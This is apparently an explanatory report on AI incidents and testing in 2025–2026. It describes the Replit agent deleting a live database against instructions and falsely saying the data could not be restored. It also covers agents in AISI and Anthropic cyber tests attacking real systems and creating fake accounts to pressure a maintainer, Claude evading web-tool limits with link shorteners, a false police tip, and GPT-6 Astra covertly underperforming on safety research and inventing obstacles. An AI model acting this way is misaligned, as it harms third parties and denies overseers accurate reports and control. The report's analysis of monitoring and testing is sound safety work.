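| Deleted company database, July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | The customer | Short, because the customer could restore the data |
| Degraded answers from Claude, August and September 2025 | The software that runs the model | Users | Eight days to six weeks, depending on the fault |
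| Weaker work from Claude Code, March and April 2026 | The agent's settings and scaffold | Users | Four days to five weeks, depending on the change |

### A flattering model that passed an A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

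According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests before the release generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and completed the release on April 25. By April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

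An A/B test compares versions fairly, but only on the outcomes it records. OpenAI's test recorded ratings and usage patterns, and OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both measures, so the test was not an independent check. A shop would have the same problem if it trained its refund agent on customer ratings and then used ratings to decide whether to release it.

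OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even if A/B results looked good. It also concluded, in hindsight, that it should have given the testers' doubts more weight. To know how well such doubts predict problems, OpenAI would need to count how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

### Faults in the software that runs a model

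Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this last fault until engineers removed the workaround in August.

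Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault also affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5. If an agent normally succeeded on 88% of requests and a fault halved that rate for 0.8% of them, overall success would fall by 0.35 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a team would need to grade about 135,000 runs from before the fault and as many from after it began.

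On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common. The fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. At that rate, with the same assumptions, about 410 graded runs in each period would be enough.

The failures also clustered by user, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later messages tended to go there too. Some users had serious trouble while others saw none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and only began investigating late that month. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, made the faults harder to reproduce. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's status-site page *Model output quality* (2025) announced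 that measures against all the known causes were in place.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters more for the routing fault, because a test on a correctly configured server would not have found it.

### Two agents that failed in use

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback function.

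The results of Replit's own tests before the incident aren't public. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is the more important safeguard because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whereas Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent following it.

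The decline of Anthropic's coding agent in 2026 was more gradual. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes to the agent and says the API for calling the models was unaffected. Rerunning a benchmark on the model alone would therefore not have revealed the decline.

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
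- On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the agent lost its earlier reasoning on every later turn of that session, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but one test in a broader set later showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic removed the prompt on April 20.

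The second bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A benchmark task that runs without a long pause can't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms such reviews raise on correct code.

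Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers, and it will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for silently degrading the product for seven weeks. This criticism is unfair for the first change, which Anthropic explained in a notice inside the product, but reasonable for the other two. The article argues more broadly that developers need information during a problem, since they may otherwise spend weeks looking for the fault in their own work.

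### Tests that reached real people and systems

In 2026, agents also caused incidents during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and some safety filters off to find out the most the models could do. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

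In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* (Constellation Research) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

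Earlier tests had given some warning, and a week before the incident was discovered, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI's security staff discovered the incident itself on July 28, when they noticed an unusual transfer of data out of its systems. They contained it within about an hour of the discovery, a figure that doesn't include the time the agents had been acting unnoticed. AISI has since strengthened its monitoring and its isolation of tests. Live internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

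*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations to find out why the model attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so mistaking real targets for part of the test can't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

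Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online.

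Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The fourth dated from January, but staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass. The scan found all four known cases and no others as serious. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

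OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on July 21. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents with an automatic monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms do less harm in testing than they do with customers, because a stopped test run can be restarted.

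Agents also caused trouble in tests other than hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and less serious than that of the earlier incidents.

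Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. An offline test that counts only completed tasks would reward this, because the refund agent settles one more request if it finds a way past a $200 limit.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's own checks had not stopped the submission,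 but the police site's handling of tips limited the harm.

### Realistic tests and isolated tests

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent another false tip, but it also removes the conditions in which the problem appeared. Real websites have fees, broken forms and access limits that a test designer may not think to copy. An artificial site may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

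Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even an environment that stays isolated may contain clues about who runs it. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in an isolated AISI environment identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research activity.

Each compromise has a drawback. Testers can let an agent read websites without submitting anything, but this doesn't test whether it submits forms it shouldn't. They can permit a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, but Claude's use of link shorteners shows that an agent may get around a limit in its tools, so the network has to enforce the list. They can also have a person approve every submission, but this is slow and tests the agent only under supervision. For the refund agent, a test account at the real payment provider would preserve real delays and error messages without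 paying strangers.

Isolation seems the right default for hacking exercises, because a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Testers can still use an incident to design a safer test. After the July case, AISI built simulations of such attacks and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### From an observation to a measured difference

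OpenAI also based a test on a problem its staff had noticed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent inside the company, did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. These observations showed that there was a problem, but not that the research topic contributed to it, because hard research also produces dead ends.

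OpenAI therefore gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Reliably distinguishing 10% from 16% takes roughly 490 graded items in each group, even if the items are independent, so a few staff members comparing impressions could not have measured the difference.

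The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. A covert refusal is worse because the researcher may conclude that the idea doesn't work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior, and a program can't easily check whether an agent has tried its best.

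### From single cases to failure rates

A single case can refute a claim that something can't happen. The Replit deletion showed that telling an agent to leave a database alone is not sufficient protection. But one case doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions. Measuring that requires counting every run in which an agent could have ignored one, including those in which nothing went wrong.

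In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. All the runs used one challenge, which asked for an attack, with internet access on and safeguards off. If the runs are independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 10% and 36%. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The rates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, but this doesn't establish that AISI's test was that much more dangerous, because Anthropic's total includes every transcript in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In many of them, Claude may never have had a connection or a real target.

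Neither figure gives a rate for ordinary work. Anthropic thinks its hacking incidents are unlikely to recur when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. That is plausible for attacks, but the web-page tests show that milder overstepping can happen without such a request. AISI likewise cautions that its test conditions don't reflect commercial use. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the invited organisations that use Mythos 5 also get it without the safety filters built into its public counterpart, so their use is closer to the test conditions than most customers' use is.

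Published cases are also a biased selection, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. The fullest accounts come from the companies responsible, which know the most about what happened but also choose what to leave out. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches.

Incident databases collect such cases, mostly from public sources. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and label news reports. The OECD calls an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was only plausible. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the cases Anthropic disclosed in July.

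Other entries show why the number of records is a poor measure of agents' reliability. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) is classed as an incident, but the failure was in Anthropic's automated enforcement of its rules, not in an agent doing a customer's work. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) records a hazard, where nothing had gone wrong yet. The totals also depend on press coverage and how many people use AI. If use of agents triples while their failure rate halves, the number of failures still rises by half. The databases are more useful as a source of test cases. A shop could search them for incidents involving wrong payments or deleted records, then check whether its own agent could make the same mistakes.

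### Duties to monitor and report

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce this with fines on August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

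The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their providers must follow a plan for monitoring the system after release and normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. But in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

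It is less clear whether the Act covers incidents during tests. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reached the internet by mistake doesn't clearly fit either category. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exemption applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

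California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, usually within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would exclude a false tip that nobody read. NIST's work, including its 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems, imposes no duties. Its older risk management framework recommends plans for collecting users' feedback, overriding a system and responding to incidents.

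The EU and Californian deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident. A 15-day limit would therefore not have started for Anthropic's January case until August, when its staff came across the transcripts.
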